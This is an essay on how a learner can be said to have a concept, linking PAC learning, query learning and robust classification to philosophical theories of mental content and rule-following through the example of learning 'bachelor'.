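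Aaronson's theorem about quantum states shows that a learner needs far fewer measurements if it can ignore unusual cases. A complete description of a state of n qubits, the units of quantum information, has 4^n independent parameters. For eight qubits, an experimenter might have to set the detector in 65,536 different ways. But if the experimenter only wants to predict most of the measurements that will actually come up, the number of measurements needed grows only in proportion to n.

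Valiant goes further than Vazirani. He imagines a robot that can recognise elephants and teaches the other robots by exclaiming "elephant" whenever one appears. He requires only that teacher and learners agree on the overwhelming majority of natural inputs, and he considers their behaviour on unnatural inputs irrelevant. He concludes that a learnable concept is just a short program that distinguishes some natural inputs from others, and that thought experiments about unnatural situations "may be meaningless activities". If he is right, premise 2 is true but does not count against the newcomer, because Tom with a ring on is an unnatural input.

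This is a good account of which errors are worth the effort to avoid, but a less convincing account of which concept someone has. Suppose the person who learned "chair" buys a ticket to an art gallery. Her rule for chairs hasn't changed, but she will now meet the sculptures. It would be odd if buying a ticket had changed which concept she has, and more natural to think that her rule was always wrong about the sculptures and that this has begun to matter. Similarly, if Tom puts on his grandfather's ring one morning, the newcomer and her teacher will disagree about him at once. Neither has learned or forgotten anything, so their rules must already have differed the night before.

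A learner also cannot tell from the sample alone whether future cases will come from the same distribution. *A Theory of Machine Learning* (Kim and Kang, 2024) argues that this makes Valiant's definition of learning circular, because the machine would first have to learn the distribution. I think this goes too far, because the theorem requires only that the two distributions be the same, not that the learner know they are. But a newcomer who wants to rely on the theorem needs a reason from outside the sample to think that unmarried men won't start wearing rings.

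### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman found a similar gap in ordinary induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* quotes his definition of "grue", a word that applies to things examined before some future time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every green emerald examined before t is also grue, so until t the evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". The two generalisations disagree only about emeralds that nobody examines before t.

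In Valiant's model, the date of examination is another feature of each case. Every example is dated before t, so emeralds examined later have probability zero in the sample, and the theorem guarantees nothing about them. One difference from the ring is that t eventually arrives, and anyone who expected blue emeralds finds out whether they were right. Goodman's puzzle is about which generalisation the evidence supports, whereas Saul Kripke's later puzzle about following a rule is about which rule a speaker meant.

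Goodman pointed out that the simplicity of a hypothesis depends on vocabulary, so preferring simpler hypotheses solves his problem only if the vocabulary makes the right hypothesis simpler. In our vocabulary, this preference would help the newcomer, because the teacher's rule has two requirements and hers has three. But if "bleen" means blue when examined before t and green otherwise, people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen". Similarly, if the town's language had the word "lorn" for an unmarried man without a ring and "gilt" for an unmarried man with one, the newcomer's rule would be "lorn" and the teacher's would be the longer "lorn or gilt".

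Aaronson replies that changing the vocabulary usually lengthens descriptions by a limited factor, which matters less as learning problems grow. He admits that the choice of words could still matter for predicting the colour of emeralds. It could also matter for the ring, because the two rules differ by only one requirement, and adding one word to the vocabulary can make the longer rule the shorter one.

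Some computer scientists have taken the theorem as a justification for preferring simple hypotheses. Few hypotheses are short, so a learner who considers only those has a small H and needs fewer examples. Daniel Herrmann rejects this argument in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020), where he proves a very similar theorem that would equally justify preferring complex hypotheses. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, object that there may be no "most complex" hypotheses to prefer, because a hypothesis can have infinitely many representations. But they agree that the theorem doesn't show that simple hypotheses are more credible. The theorem requires only that H be small enough and contain the target. Ordering hypotheses by simplicity is convenient for the search, since a learner can start with the shortest and work up.

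The newcomer must choose between two rules in H that both fit every example and have an error rate of zero, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either. Preferring the simpler rule would decide between them, but not always correctly. Suppose another teacher uses "bachelor" only for unmarried men who are not priests, and the town has no priests. A learner who prefers short rules will settle on "unmarried man" and will wrongly call an unmarried priest a bachelor if one arrives.

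The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an argument for "green" that does not appeal to simplicity. Assume that either all emeralds are green or all are grue, meaning green if examined before some time t and blue otherwise. A method that predicts green until a blue emerald appears, then switches to the version of "grue" with the matching t, eventually reaches the truth in either case. A method that always predicts that the emeralds are about to turn blue never settles on the truth if they are all green. The argument works in any vocabulary, but it depends on which sequences of observations are possible, and it does not rule out every method that starts by predicting "grue".

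This argument does not apply to the ring. The first method works because, if the emeralds are grue, a blue one will turn up and correct it. In the town, no unmarried man ever puts on a ring, so whichever rule the newcomer starts with, nothing she sees will correct it.

### Asking about chosen cases

A learner can settle with a single question what observation leaves open. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) studies learners who can choose what to ask. In a membership query, the learner presents a case and the teacher says whether it is an instance of the concept. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole rule, and the teacher accepts it or gives a counterexample. Angluin gives the example of someone learning which poker hands beat which. The learner can show the teacher two hands and ask whether the first wins. The learner can also propose that a hand wins if it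 contains two or three cards of equal value, and the teacher can refute this with a pair of twos that loses to a pair of jacks.

The newcomer can test the ring clause with one membership query, by asking whether an unmarried man who wears a wedding ring is a bachelor. She could find the teacher's rule exactly, from among all 1,048,576, with twenty such queries. A person with all twenty features is a bachelor under every rule on her list, so she asks, for each feature, whether a person who lacks only that feature is still a bachelor. The teacher's rule requires the features for which the answer is "no". Carnap's linguist was making membership queries when he asked Karl about horses with horns.

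Queries are not always so efficient. Angluin considers concepts that each apply to exactly one string of n zeros and ones. The learner has to find the right string by trying one after another, which can take 1,048,575 queries with twenty digits. There are as many of these concepts as there are rules on the newcomer's list, so by the sampling theorem, 1,847 examples are again enough for approximate learning. So few are enough because a learner who never sees the right string in the sample will probably lose little by being wrong about it.

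The teacher also has to be able to answer the learner's questions. Angluin suggests that a human expert may not be able to answer equivalence queries reliably, and that checking the proposed rule against random examples may be a practical substitute. She proves that a learner taught this way will probably learn an approximately correct rule. But a teacher who checked the newcomer's rule against people in the town would accept it, while one who thought about the word would reject it and mention a man like Tom. Valiant says that his oracle might be a human expert or a database of past observations, but a database of the town's residents would have no entry for an unmarried man with a ring.

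Some cases are also hard to construct. Angluin gives the example of a system learning to recognise tumours, which might have to produce a realistic X-ray with just the features in question. She suggests it may be easier in such situations to ask about a whole kind of case. The newcomer could ask whether anyone who wears a wedding ring can be a bachelor, without describing Tom. Even then, some questions may have no answer, as when Karl didn't know what to call the man-hawk.

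### Requiring correctness near natural cases

Valiant ignores unnatural cases, and Carnap counts every case one can describe without contradiction. A compromise is to require correct answers about cases close to natural ones. For example, Tom wearing his grandfather's ring differs from the usual Tom in only one feature.

In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019), Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues studied whether a learner can meet this requirement using random examples. They measure the distance between two cases by the number of yes-or-no features on which they differ, so the "ball" of radius ρ around a case x contains every case that differs from x on at most ρ features. For a hypothesis h and a target c, they define the "exact in the ball" risk as the probability that the ball around a case x drawn from D contains a case z with h(z) ≠ c(z). The "constant in the ball" risk is instead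 the probability that the ball contains a z with h(z) ≠ c(x), which means that h gives some case in the ball an answer different from the correct answer for x.

Suppose that 30% of the men in the town are unmarried and wear no ring, 50% are married and wear a ring, and 20% are married but wear no ring. The table gives the risks for these men when ρ is 1.

| Rule | Ordinary error | Exact in the ball | Constant in the ball |
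|---|---|---|---|
| "Bachelor" | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| "Unmarried male who does not wear a wedding ring" | 0% | 80% | 50% |

The 80% consists of the unmarried men, who could put on a ring, and the married men with rings, who could have stayed single. Either change gives an unmarried man with a ring, about whom the two rules disagree. In the last column, the correct rule does worse than the rival because any man in the town would have been classified differently if his marital status had been different, and this counts as an error under the constant definition. That definition suits changes that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a little noise in a photograph. The exact definition is clearly better for testing whether someone has a concept, and Gourdeau and colleagues also prefer it. They note one drawback, which is that whoever calculates the risk needs to know the right answers for cases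 outside the sample.

They give an example that resembles the ring. Suppose that in a second town all the married men wear rings and none of the unmarried men do. A teacher tosses a coin to decide whether a new word will mean "unmarried" or "without a ring", and then points out examples among the men. The examples are the same either way. But changing either feature of any man makes the two meanings disagree about him, so any rule the learner adopts must misclassify the altered man under at least one of them. The rule's risks for the two meanings therefore add up to at least 100%, and for one of them the risk is at least 50%. An ordinary PAC learner would have no difficulty, because both meanings classify everyone in the town correctly.

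Their main impossibility result extends this to almost every class of concepts. A learner that must succeed under every distribution can learn a class robustly from a reasonable number of random examples only if the class is trivial, meaning that it contains at most two concepts, which disagree about every case, like "bachelor" and "not a bachelor". The result holds even if only one feature may change and the learner has unlimited computing power.

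Suppose two concepts agree about some cases and disagree about others. If we turn a case they agree about into one they disagree about by changing one feature at a time, some single change must take us from agreement to disagreement. If almost every case the learner meets is like the one just before that change, the sample will probably fit both concepts, even though they disagree about a case only one feature away. No sample size is large enough to prevent this for every distribution, because the cases that distinguish the concepts can always be rarer.

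The theorem covers learners who have only random examples and must be prepared for any distribution, so other learners may still get nearby hypothetical cases right. As Gourdeau and colleagues point out, a learner who can make membership queries can learn rules like the newcomer's exactly, and therefore robustly.

They also found that random examples are enough for such rules under some distributions, if the number of features that may change grows no faster than the logarithm of the total number. The distribution must be one in which changing a single feature never makes a case more than a fixed number of times more or less likely. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) adds results for decision lists (ordered series of if-then tests) and explains how keeping ordinary error low can also limit robust error. But the condition on the distribution requires every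 combination of features to have a nonzero probability. It fails in the newcomer's town, where unmarried men with rings have probability zero. Where the condition holds, even the rarest cases are natural, so none are hypothetical in the sense used here.

Another of their constructions shows how much harder robust learning can be than ordinary learning. They start with a class of concepts that is difficult to learn and add a tag to every case that gives the correct answer. Ordinary learning then becomes trivial, because the learner only has to read the tag. A robust learner cannot rely on the tag, because it must still answer correctly when the tag is changed. They repeat the other features enough times that changing a few copies doesn't remove the information needed for the right answer. But they prove that any efficient way of learning the tagged concepts robustly would also give an efficient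 way of learning the original ones. Similarly, if every bachelor in the town wore a badge, the gate at the men's club could identify bachelors by their badges, but it would also let in any married man who borrowed one.

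## Which concept a learner has when its answers go wrong

When the newcomer says that Tom, who is wearing his grandfather's ring, is not a bachelor, she may mean by "bachelor" what everyone else does and be wrong, or she may mean "unmarried man without a ring" and be right. She would use the same words in either case, so some other fact about her must determine which she means. Philosophers looking for this fact often start with the example of a frog.

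### The frog and the disjunction problem

A frog shoots out its tongue when something small, dark and moving crosses its field of view. In a pond this usually gets it a fly, but it will also snap at a small dark pellet that an experimenter flicks past. The same state of the frog's visual system triggers the tongue both times. The frog is wrong about the pellet if that state means "fly", but right if it means "small, dark, moving thing", even though it gets no food.

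On the simplest causal theory, a mental state means whatever causes it. Flies and pellets both cause the frog's state, so it means "fly or pellet", and the frog has made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) illustrates it with Joan, who sees a small fox and thinks it is a cat. Because a fox caused her thought, the simple theory counts foxes among the things the thought is true of, and it makes any other apparent mistake correct in the same way.

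The frog responds to too much and the newcomer to too little, but on this theory neither is mistaken. Unmarried men with rings don't make the newcomer think "bachelor", so the theory implies that her word doesn't cover them and that she is right about Tom. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, gives the example of someone who mistakes certain cows for horses on dark nights, and whose word "horse" would mean "horse or cow" on such a theory. He objects that if whatever seems right to a speaker is right, there is no such thing as using a word correctly.

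A better theory should distinguish between two newcomers, Alice and Nora, who both say that Tom is not a bachelor. When the teacher explains why he is one, Alice admits her mistake, while Nora says that the teacher must be talking about something else. Intuitively, only Nora was using the rival concept.

### Dretske and the learning period

In 1981 the philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that the learning period determines what a response means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes how this would work for someone learning to recognize dogs. A teacher trains the learner, in good light and with a clear view, to respond to real dogs and not to foxes or stuffed dogs. Training ends when the response has acquired the function of registering dogs. If a fox triggers the response after that, the learner has made a mistake.

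Fodor objected that learning has no clear end, because children go on using a word both correctly and incorrectly for a long time. He also argued that a fox that triggers the response just after training would have triggered it just before training ended, had it appeared then. We could therefore equally well say that the learner acquired a response to dogs or foxes, and that no fox happened to appear during training. If Dretske replied that the teacher meant the learner to pick out only dogs, he would be taking the teacher's thoughts for granted, when his theory is meant to explain how thoughts come to be about anything.

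Alice and Nora both finished their lessons without meeting an unmarried man who wore a ring. If we count only the people they met, each learned to respond both to bachelors and to unmarried men without rings, since these were the same people. If we also count people they might have met, we have to include the case where Tom, who is unmarried, walked past wearing his ring on the last day while the teacher was looking elsewhere. Neither woman would have classified him as a bachelor, so both learned the rival concept, "unmarried man without a ring". Both ways of counting therefore give the same result for Alice as for Nora.

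Mentioning the teacher is less objectionable in the town example than in Dretske's theory. The teacher already has thoughts about bachelors, and anyone who only wants to know what Alice means can use them. But this explains Alice's concept in terms of the teacher's concept, which then has to be explained by someone else's.

A related proposal counts only the causes that operate in normal conditions. Tom's ring would then be like bad light or a disguise, and both women would be wrong about him. Fodor asked why a response that only dogs cause in good light should mean "dog" and not "dog in good light". The same question arises about the ring, which may hide a bachelor from Nora or may stop Tom from being what she calls a bachelor. We can't say which until we know what she means by the word.

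### Fodor on which link depends on which

Fodor's own theory compares the causes of a thought with one another. On this theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, a symbol "X" in someone's mind means X if three conditions hold.

1. It is a law that Xs cause "X".
2. If Ys, which are not Xs, also cause "X", then their doing so depends on Xs' causing "X", and Xs' causing "X" does not depend in the same way on Ys' doing so.
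3. The dependence holds at a single time, so that breaking the link from Xs would break the link from Ys at once.

*How to Acquire a Concept* (Margolis 1998) applies this to a crumpled bag that looks like a cat at night. If cats did not make us think "cat", the bag wouldn't either. But if we learned to tell such bags from cats, cats would still make us think "cat". So the thought means "cat", and a person who has it about the bag is mistaken. Condition 3 rules out cases like Pavlov's dog, where the bell makes the dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but the dog's salivation does not mean "food".

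By these conditions, the frog's state seems to mean "small, dark, moving thing". If flies turned white, they would no longer set off the tongue, but pellets still would. If the frog stopped responding to small, dark, moving things, it would also stop responding to flies. The link from flies therefore depends on the link from small, dark, moving things, but not the other way around.

Nora's case is similar. If every unmarried man in the town put on a ring, none of them would make her think "bachelor", though an unmarried visitor without a ring still would. If ringless unmarried men stopped making her think "bachelor", no unmarried man would. Bachelors make her think "bachelor" only because ringless ones do, so she has the rival concept. For Alice the dependence is reversed. Ringless unmarried men make her think "bachelor" because she takes them to be bachelors, and unmarried men would still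 make her think it if she stopped caring about rings. Condition 2 concerns things that are not Xs, and every unmarried man without a ring is a bachelor, so applying it here stretches it a little. But it gives the intuitive result for both women.

The theory has serious problems as an explanation of meaning. A well-placed electrode could produce the brain activity that is someone's dog thought even if dogs didn't, and condition 2 would then fail. Another problem arises if dogs cause dog thoughts only through a certain pattern on the retina. If dogs looked different, they would stop causing the thoughts, but the pattern would still cause them. The theory then implies that the thoughts are about the pattern, which puts us in the same position as the frog. In reality, many different sights and sounds lead to thoughts of dogs, but then there may be no single link on which all the others depend.

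Indistinguishable substances are also a problem. Before chemists could tell jadeite from nephrite, people called both jade. Anything that stopped one from causing jade thoughts would have stopped the other, so the dependence ran both ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the thoughts could not have meant "jadeite", "nephrite" or even "jade". Margolis instead treats a lack of asymmetry as a reason to think that a concept covers both substances, if someone who could tell them apart would still apply it to both. This is surely right about jade, but it relies on what people would do after learning some chemistry.

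The most damaging objection is that the theory may be circular. It is hard to see why foxes would produce a pattern of brain activity only because dogs do. The obvious explanation is that the pattern means "dog" and people mistake foxes for dogs, but this uses meaning to explain the dependence, when the dependence was supposed to explain meaning. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* adds that Fodor's critics and defenders must ask whether the conditions hold for actual thinkers, not only consider imaginary cases in which they hold. Alice and Nora satisfy the conditions only because their story was written that way.

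Someone who only wants to distinguish Alice from Nora can accept some circularity. It is harder to tell whether the teacher's explanation revealed the concept Alice already had or gave her a new one. Under condition 3, the answer depends on what was true of Alice when she rejected Tom. Something about her must already have made her ready to take the teacher's word.

### Margolis on signs and hidden natures

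Margolis describes what such readiness could consist of. Most people recognise cats by what he calls a syndrome, a set of easily noticed properties such as a cat's shape, walk and sounds. A skunk made up to look like a cat can have the syndrome too. But people also believe that a hidden property makes something a cat and normally causes the syndrome, even if they have no idea what that property is. They think "cat" when they see the disguised skunk, but take it back if they find out that it lacks this property.

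His account of how a child acquires the concept "bee" uses the same elements. The child already believes that some categories have hidden natures, and she tends to notice the properties that go with them, especially shape. She sees some bees, records how they look and move, and attaches the record to a new mental symbol. She assumes that anything with the same hidden nature as these creatures is the same kind of thing. Her symbol therefore comes to mean "bee", even though a good plastic bee would fool her. The record doesn't define the concept, and another child could acquire it with a different record.

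On this account, a child can classify an altered case wrongly and still have the target concept, as long as she would withdraw her answer if she learned more. The frog may spit out the pellet, but it has no belief about the hidden nature of flies, and so no view about the pellet to correct.

Bachelors have no hidden nature as bees do, and Margolis limits this model to natural kinds. For other concepts, he suggests that learners may defer to people who know more. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he could rely on people who can. Fodor preferred to say that Putnam can tell them apart by asking a botanist, just as one can tell acids from bases by using litmus paper. Alice uses her teacher in much the same way. When she rejected Tom, she was already disposed, unlike Nora, to let the teacher overrule her, so the correction need not have changed her concept.

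Fodor later questioned whether anyone can learn a concept by trying out rules. To test whether bachelors are unmarried men without rings, Nora must already be able to think about unmarried men without rings, so the test can't be how she acquired that concept. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, reply with the example of a dancer who watches a complicated Scottish dance several times and corrects her idea of the steps. She first represents the whole sequence when she realises which single move she has left out, and by then she already has all her evidence.

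This reply seems sound, but Fodor's argument complicates it. Nora can think about unmarried men by combining the concepts "unmarried" and "man". If the concept "bachelor" is just that combination, she has it, but has attached the word to a different concept. A child who cannot build "bee" out of other concepts has no such second way to think about bees, so if her only symbol for them means "bee-shaped thing", she lacks the concept "bee".

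### What the response is for

A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood. Several philosophers argue that a mental state can be wrong because it too can fail to perform its function. Roughly, a thing's function is whatever earlier things of its type did that led natural selection, or learning, to preserve the type.

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander disagree about what the frog's visual state means. Millikan looks at how the frog uses the state. The system that darts out the tongue has survived because it fed the frog's ancestors, and it fed them when the state coincided with food, so she thinks the state means that there is frog food here. Neander looks at what the frog's visual system can respond to. It cannot detect nutritional value, so natural selection cannot have favoured it for doing so, and she thinks the state means that there is something small, dark and moving.

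David Papineau starts with desires, which he says represent the effects for which selection or learning preserved them. A belief then represents the condition under which acting on that belief is guaranteed to satisfy the desire. If someone who wants food goes to the fridge, the belief behind the action is that there is food in the fridge. Papineau at first doubted whether creatures without beliefs and desires have states with any definite content, but he later extended his theory to cover them.

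| View | What the frog's state means | Is it wrong about the pellet? |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan | frog food | yes |
| Neander | something small, dark and moving | no |
| Papineau's earlier view | nothing definite | no definite answer |

Neander's frog can still make mistakes. A frog with brain damage may snap at an experimenter's hand or at its own leg.

For Nora, the relevant history is learning rather than evolution. Suppose that she finds guests for a matchmaker's dinners, and that she has come to rely on her idea of a bachelor because the dinners go well. They go well because the guests are unmarried, not because their fingers are bare. Accounts like Millikan's and Papineau's, which look at how a representation leads to success, would then suggest that Nora's thought is about unmarried men. On these accounts she is wrong about Tom, whatever she would say to the teacher, while Fodor's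 theory gives the opposite answer.

The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a species, the kimu, to show how strange this kind of result can be. Kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that responds to red. Those kimu enjoy this state, so they climb a hill each morning to see the red sunrise. This keeps them away from snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the brain state represents the absence of snorf, yet the kimu would walk up to a red flag planted among the snorf. Pietroski thinks the state plainly represents red. Millikan accepts the consequence that Pietroski finds absurd, and Carolyn Price argues that a wish to avoid snorf gives the kimu a better reason to climb. Neander's theory also implies that the state represents red, because red is what the kimu can detect.

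The flag is a hypothetical case, and for Millikan the kimu's response to it is just a mistake. So if a concept's function determines its content, what a learner would do in a hypothetical case may not reveal which concept it has. This is easier to accept for kimu than for Nora, because she can explain that she doesn't count men with rings. It would be odd to tell her that the success of some dinners shows she means something else.

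Functional accounts also have trouble with properties that always occur together. Fodor imagines a pond in which all flies are small, dark and moving, and nothing else is. Snapping at flies was then exactly as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so the frog's history seems to fit either description of the function. The town is like this pond because every bachelor Nora has found for the matchmaker was also an unmarried man without a ring.

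Millikan can reply that food value explains why snapping helped the frogs, and Neander can reply that darkness and movement explain why they snapped. Each reply separates the properties, but the two select different ones. Asking what explains success may also select a concept other than the intended one. The dinners go well because the guests are free to marry, and an unmarried priest would be no use to the matchmaker. By this reasoning, Nora's concept is something like "eligible man", rather than "bachelor" or the ring rival.

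The difficulty arises even without perfect coincidence. Suppose some antelopes have a change in their haemoglobin that lets them absorb more oxygen, so they can climb to richer pasture, eat better and have more young. Selection favoured the change because of this whole chain of effects, and one could describe its function by any link. The frog's visual state is likewise part of a chain from dark moving things to food and offspring.

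According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the leading theories have ample resources for answering these problems, but whether they succeed is debated. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a consensus that nobody has yet given a convincing solution. The philosopher Frances Egan, in a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, takes a similar view of informational and functional theories in general. Others accept that the frog's state has no fully definite content but deny that the same is true of human thoughts. Accepting indefinite content seems reasonable for the frog, which has few other abilities that could favour one description over another.

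If history matters this much, even perfect answers to hypothetical questions are not enough to show that a learner has a concept. Donald Davidson imagined that an accidental collision of particles produces an exact physical copy of him, Swampman. Asked about Tom, Swampman would answer as Davidson would. But he has no evolutionary or personal past, so on the standard functional accounts his states have no functions and he has no concepts. Many people find this incredible. Millikan and Neander reply that such intuitions can be wrong, just as people once naturally thought there could be water without H2O.

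### Quus

Kripke's puzzle, which he drew from Wittgenstein, concerns a person who has made no mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives an example in which Jones has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a function that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, she should answer 5 to keep using the word as she has before.

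Kripke himself calls the suggestion crazy, but it fits every sum Jones has ever done. The sceptic grants her complete knowledge of her past behaviour and of everything that has gone through her mind, and asks which of these facts made it true that she meant plus. She might mention a general instruction she gave herself, such as to count out both heaps together. But she has applied the word "count" to only finitely many heaps, so the sceptic can reinterpret that word as well. He concludes that nobody ever means anything by a word. Kripke presents this as the argument that struck him when he read Wittgenstein, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out that he does not endorse it.

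The construction works for any concept and any finite list of answers. Even if Alice now classifies Tom and a hundred other hypothetical men correctly, some possible men will not be on the list, such as an unmarried lighthouse keeper. One rule counts the keeper as a bachelor, and another does not but agrees with the first about everyone else. Alice's answers fit both rules. Goodman built "grue" in much the same way.

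The earlier result that twenty questions are enough to identify the teacher's rule assumed that the rule was one of the 1,048,576 on the newcomer's list. If a rule can pick out any set of possible people, there are 2^1,048,576 rules, because each of the 1,048,576 combinations of the twenty features can be in or out of the set. Each answer halves the number of remaining rules, so twenty answers leave 2^1,048,556. The learner would have to ask about every combination to identify the rule, and a twenty-first feature would then double the number of combinations.

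### Can dispositions settle it?

A list of past answers leaves out what a person would have said if someone had asked. Jones was surely disposed to answer 125 all along, and Carnap used such dispositions to define intension. Kripke objects that a person's dispositions are finite, that they include dispositions to make mistakes, and that they concern what she will say rather than what she should say.

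Some numbers are so large that Jones would die before she finished reading them, so she has no dispositions about how to add them. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for these numbers. Boghossian replies, following Fodor, that we often know what would happen in ideal conditions without knowing everything about those conditions. For example, we know that the volume of an ideal gas would vary inversely with its pressure, though no gas is ideal. Perhaps Jones would likewise give the right sum if she had enough time and memory. But he warns that some idealisations don't show that a thing has an ability. A tortoise would overtake a hare if it were much bigger and faster, but this doesn't mean that tortoises can outrun hares.

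In later work Boghossian raised this worry about Simon Blackburn's comparison of Jones with a glass. A glass would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri, even though we can't get it there. Boghossian points out that it would still be an ordinary glass, whereas Jones might need a brain the size of the universe to do the largest sums. With that brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't show that she has the potential to be world champion.

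This objection is less troubling for "bachelor" than for "plus", because anyone can consider Tom and his ring in a few seconds. Some rival rules may differ only about men whose descriptions are too long for anyone to read, but the newcomer's rule is not one of them.

Mistakes are a bigger problem for the view that dispositions determine meaning. Smith always forgets to carry, so he says that 19 + 19 is 28. If his dispositions determine what he means, he means a function other than addition, for which 28 is correct, and he has made no mistake. This is the disjunction problem again. Boghossian notes that causal theories of meaning are a type of dispositional theory, and that any dispositional theory needs a way to select the dispositions that determine a word's meaning. It must select all and only the dispositions to use the word correctly, without using the notion of meaning to do so.

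Agreement with the community might settle which concept a learner has. Boghossian objects that a cow that fools one person on a dark night could fool 17,000 people just like him, so on this view "horse" would still mean "horse or cow". The objection is strong for "horse" but weaker for "bachelor". If everyone in the town, including the teacher, firmly and permanently refused to call men with rings bachelors, we would probably say that they used the word differently.

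Jared Warren proposed in 2020 that Jones means plus if she is stably disposed to give the sum in nearly all normal situations. Normal situations are those in which she is clear-headed, and not drunk, exhausted or drugged. Her disposition is stable if the proportion of her answers that are wrong approaches zero as she does more sums. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone who meant a function like quus might also give the sum in these situations, and be wrong each time. To rule this out, Warren would have to add that Jones means plus in normal situations.

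Something like Warren's proposal handles the newcomers quite well. Nora is sober, rested and consistent in rejecting men with rings, so on this proposal she has the rival concept. Alice gives up her rejection of Tom after a short conversation, so hers counts as a mistake. But many clear-headed people hold a false belief for life, and the proposal gives no way to tell them from Nora.

Kripke's remaining objection is that if Jones means plus, she ought to answer 125, even if she is tired and will say something else. A description of what she would do seems to leave out this "ought". Boghossian thinks a good enough account of how her mind works when it functions properly might supply it, by distinguishing how she would ideally respond from how she does respond. Other philosophers accept that some uses of a word are correct and others incorrect, but doubt that meaning involves any obligations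 beyond that.

David Lewis appeals to differences between the possible meanings rather than to more facts about Jones. He holds that words have the most natural meaning that fits their use. Plus is more natural than "quadding" because adding continues in the same way when the numbers get large, while quadding changes. Naturalness, unlike simplicity, is supposed to be independent of vocabulary, so the invented words "lorn" and "gilt" would make no difference to it. Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness covers both properties like being green and functions like addition. Another objection is that Jones knows what she means without comparing it with the alternatives.

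Lewis's idea would eliminate the rule about the lighthouse keeper. It would do less to settle what Nora means, because her use of the word doesn't fit the more natural rule. We would first have to decide whether her rejection of Tom is a mistake that we can reasonably set aside when interpreting her.

Boghossian thinks that facts about the content of thoughts may be real without reducing to facts of any other kind. Kripke calls this sort of answer desperate, because it leaves such facts mysterious. But the sceptic's conclusion is worse, because if every statement about what a sentence means were false, no sentence would mean anything, and a sentence with no meaning cannot be false. Boghossian argues that a subtler version, on which such statements are neither true nor false, is also inconsistent. If he is right, the sceptic's argument must contain a fault, though philosophers disagree about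 where.

### How often the demand can be repeated

Someone who doubts that a learner has the target concept can always ask about one more hypothetical case. If Alice answers correctly about Tom, the doubter can ask about the lighthouse keeper, and then about a man with a ring through his nose. No finite test logically rules out every rival concept. If that were a good reason to deny that Alice has the concept "bachelor", it would be an equally good reason to deny that her teacher has it, since the teacher has also given only finitely many answers. An argument that Alice lacks the concept therefore needs more than the existence of a rival that fits her answers.

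Nora has given the wrong answer about Tom and stands by it, and her training explains how she could have acquired the ring clause. There is no comparable evidence that Alice has a special rule for lighthouse keepers. A tester who knew that all the unmarried men in the lessons were under forty would have a good reason to ask about an older one. A tester who has tried the differences that the training left open, and heard sensible answers, is generalising from evidence in the ordinary way. The next answer could still surprise the tester, who would then have to find out again whether the learner had made a mistake or had meant something else all along.

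## Recognising instances and understanding the concept

Alice and Nora both check a man's hand for a ring before they call him a bachelor. This works in the town because every man with a ring there has a wife, and it is quicker than consulting the marriage register. The automatic gate at the men's club also checks for a ring and is just as accurate. If reliably recognising bachelors were enough for understanding what a bachelor is, the gate would understand it too. Few people want to say this about a gate, but the answer is less obvious for a pigeon, and some philosophers think that understanding a concept is largely an ability to recognise when it applies.

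### Identification procedures and cores

Psychologists often separate a concept's core from its identification procedure. The core determines what falls under the concept and how it relates to other concepts, while the identification procedure is the set of signs people use to pick out instances quickly. The core of "grandmother" is presumably "mother of a parent", but people usually recognise grandmothers by grey hair, wrinkles and glasses. Margolis and Laurence (2003), in *Concepts*, point out that these signs are a poor guide to who is a grandmother. Mrs Doubtfire, the elderly woman whom Robin Williams's character impersonates in a film, has the signs but isn't a grandmother, and Tina Turner was a grandmother who lacked them.

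The distinction matters because of experiments on typicality, in which people say that robins are better examples of birds than chickens are. They also answer "Is a robin a bird?" faster than "Is a chicken a bird?", and make fewer mistakes about typical cases. Many psychologists concluded that concepts are prototypes, meaning lists of features that instances tend to have, and that a thing falls under the concept if it has enough of them. On this view, people's concept of a bird consists of the information they use to recognise birds.

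Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman tested the reasoning behind this conclusion in *What Some Concepts Might Not Be* (1983). They chose concepts with clear definitions, such as "even number", and asked volunteers to rate how good an example each instance was. The volunteers rated 4 a better even number than 106, and people were quicker to confirm that highly rated instances belonged to their categories. In a further experiment, volunteers first said whether membership could come in degrees. Those who said that a number is either even or not still graded even numbers when asked.

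Volunteers who rated 106 a poor example of an even number still considered it fully even. They knew that a number is even if it is divisible by two, so their ratings must have come from something other than this rule, perhaps from how readily each number comes to mind. Typicality ratings therefore can't show that a concept lacks a definition, but they don't show that it has one either, and Margolis and Laurence stress how few undisputed definitions philosophers have found. The experiment works for "even number" because everyone already agrees on its definition.

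Applied to the newcomers, the distinction suggests that Alice keeps the ring clause in her identification procedure and Nora keeps it in the core. The gate has an identification procedure but no core. This describes the difference but doesn't give an observer a way to detect it. Researchers can ask people what they would say if the signs and the rule conflicted, and the volunteers would answer immediately about 106. Researchers who work with animals need another method.

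### Ants and their dead

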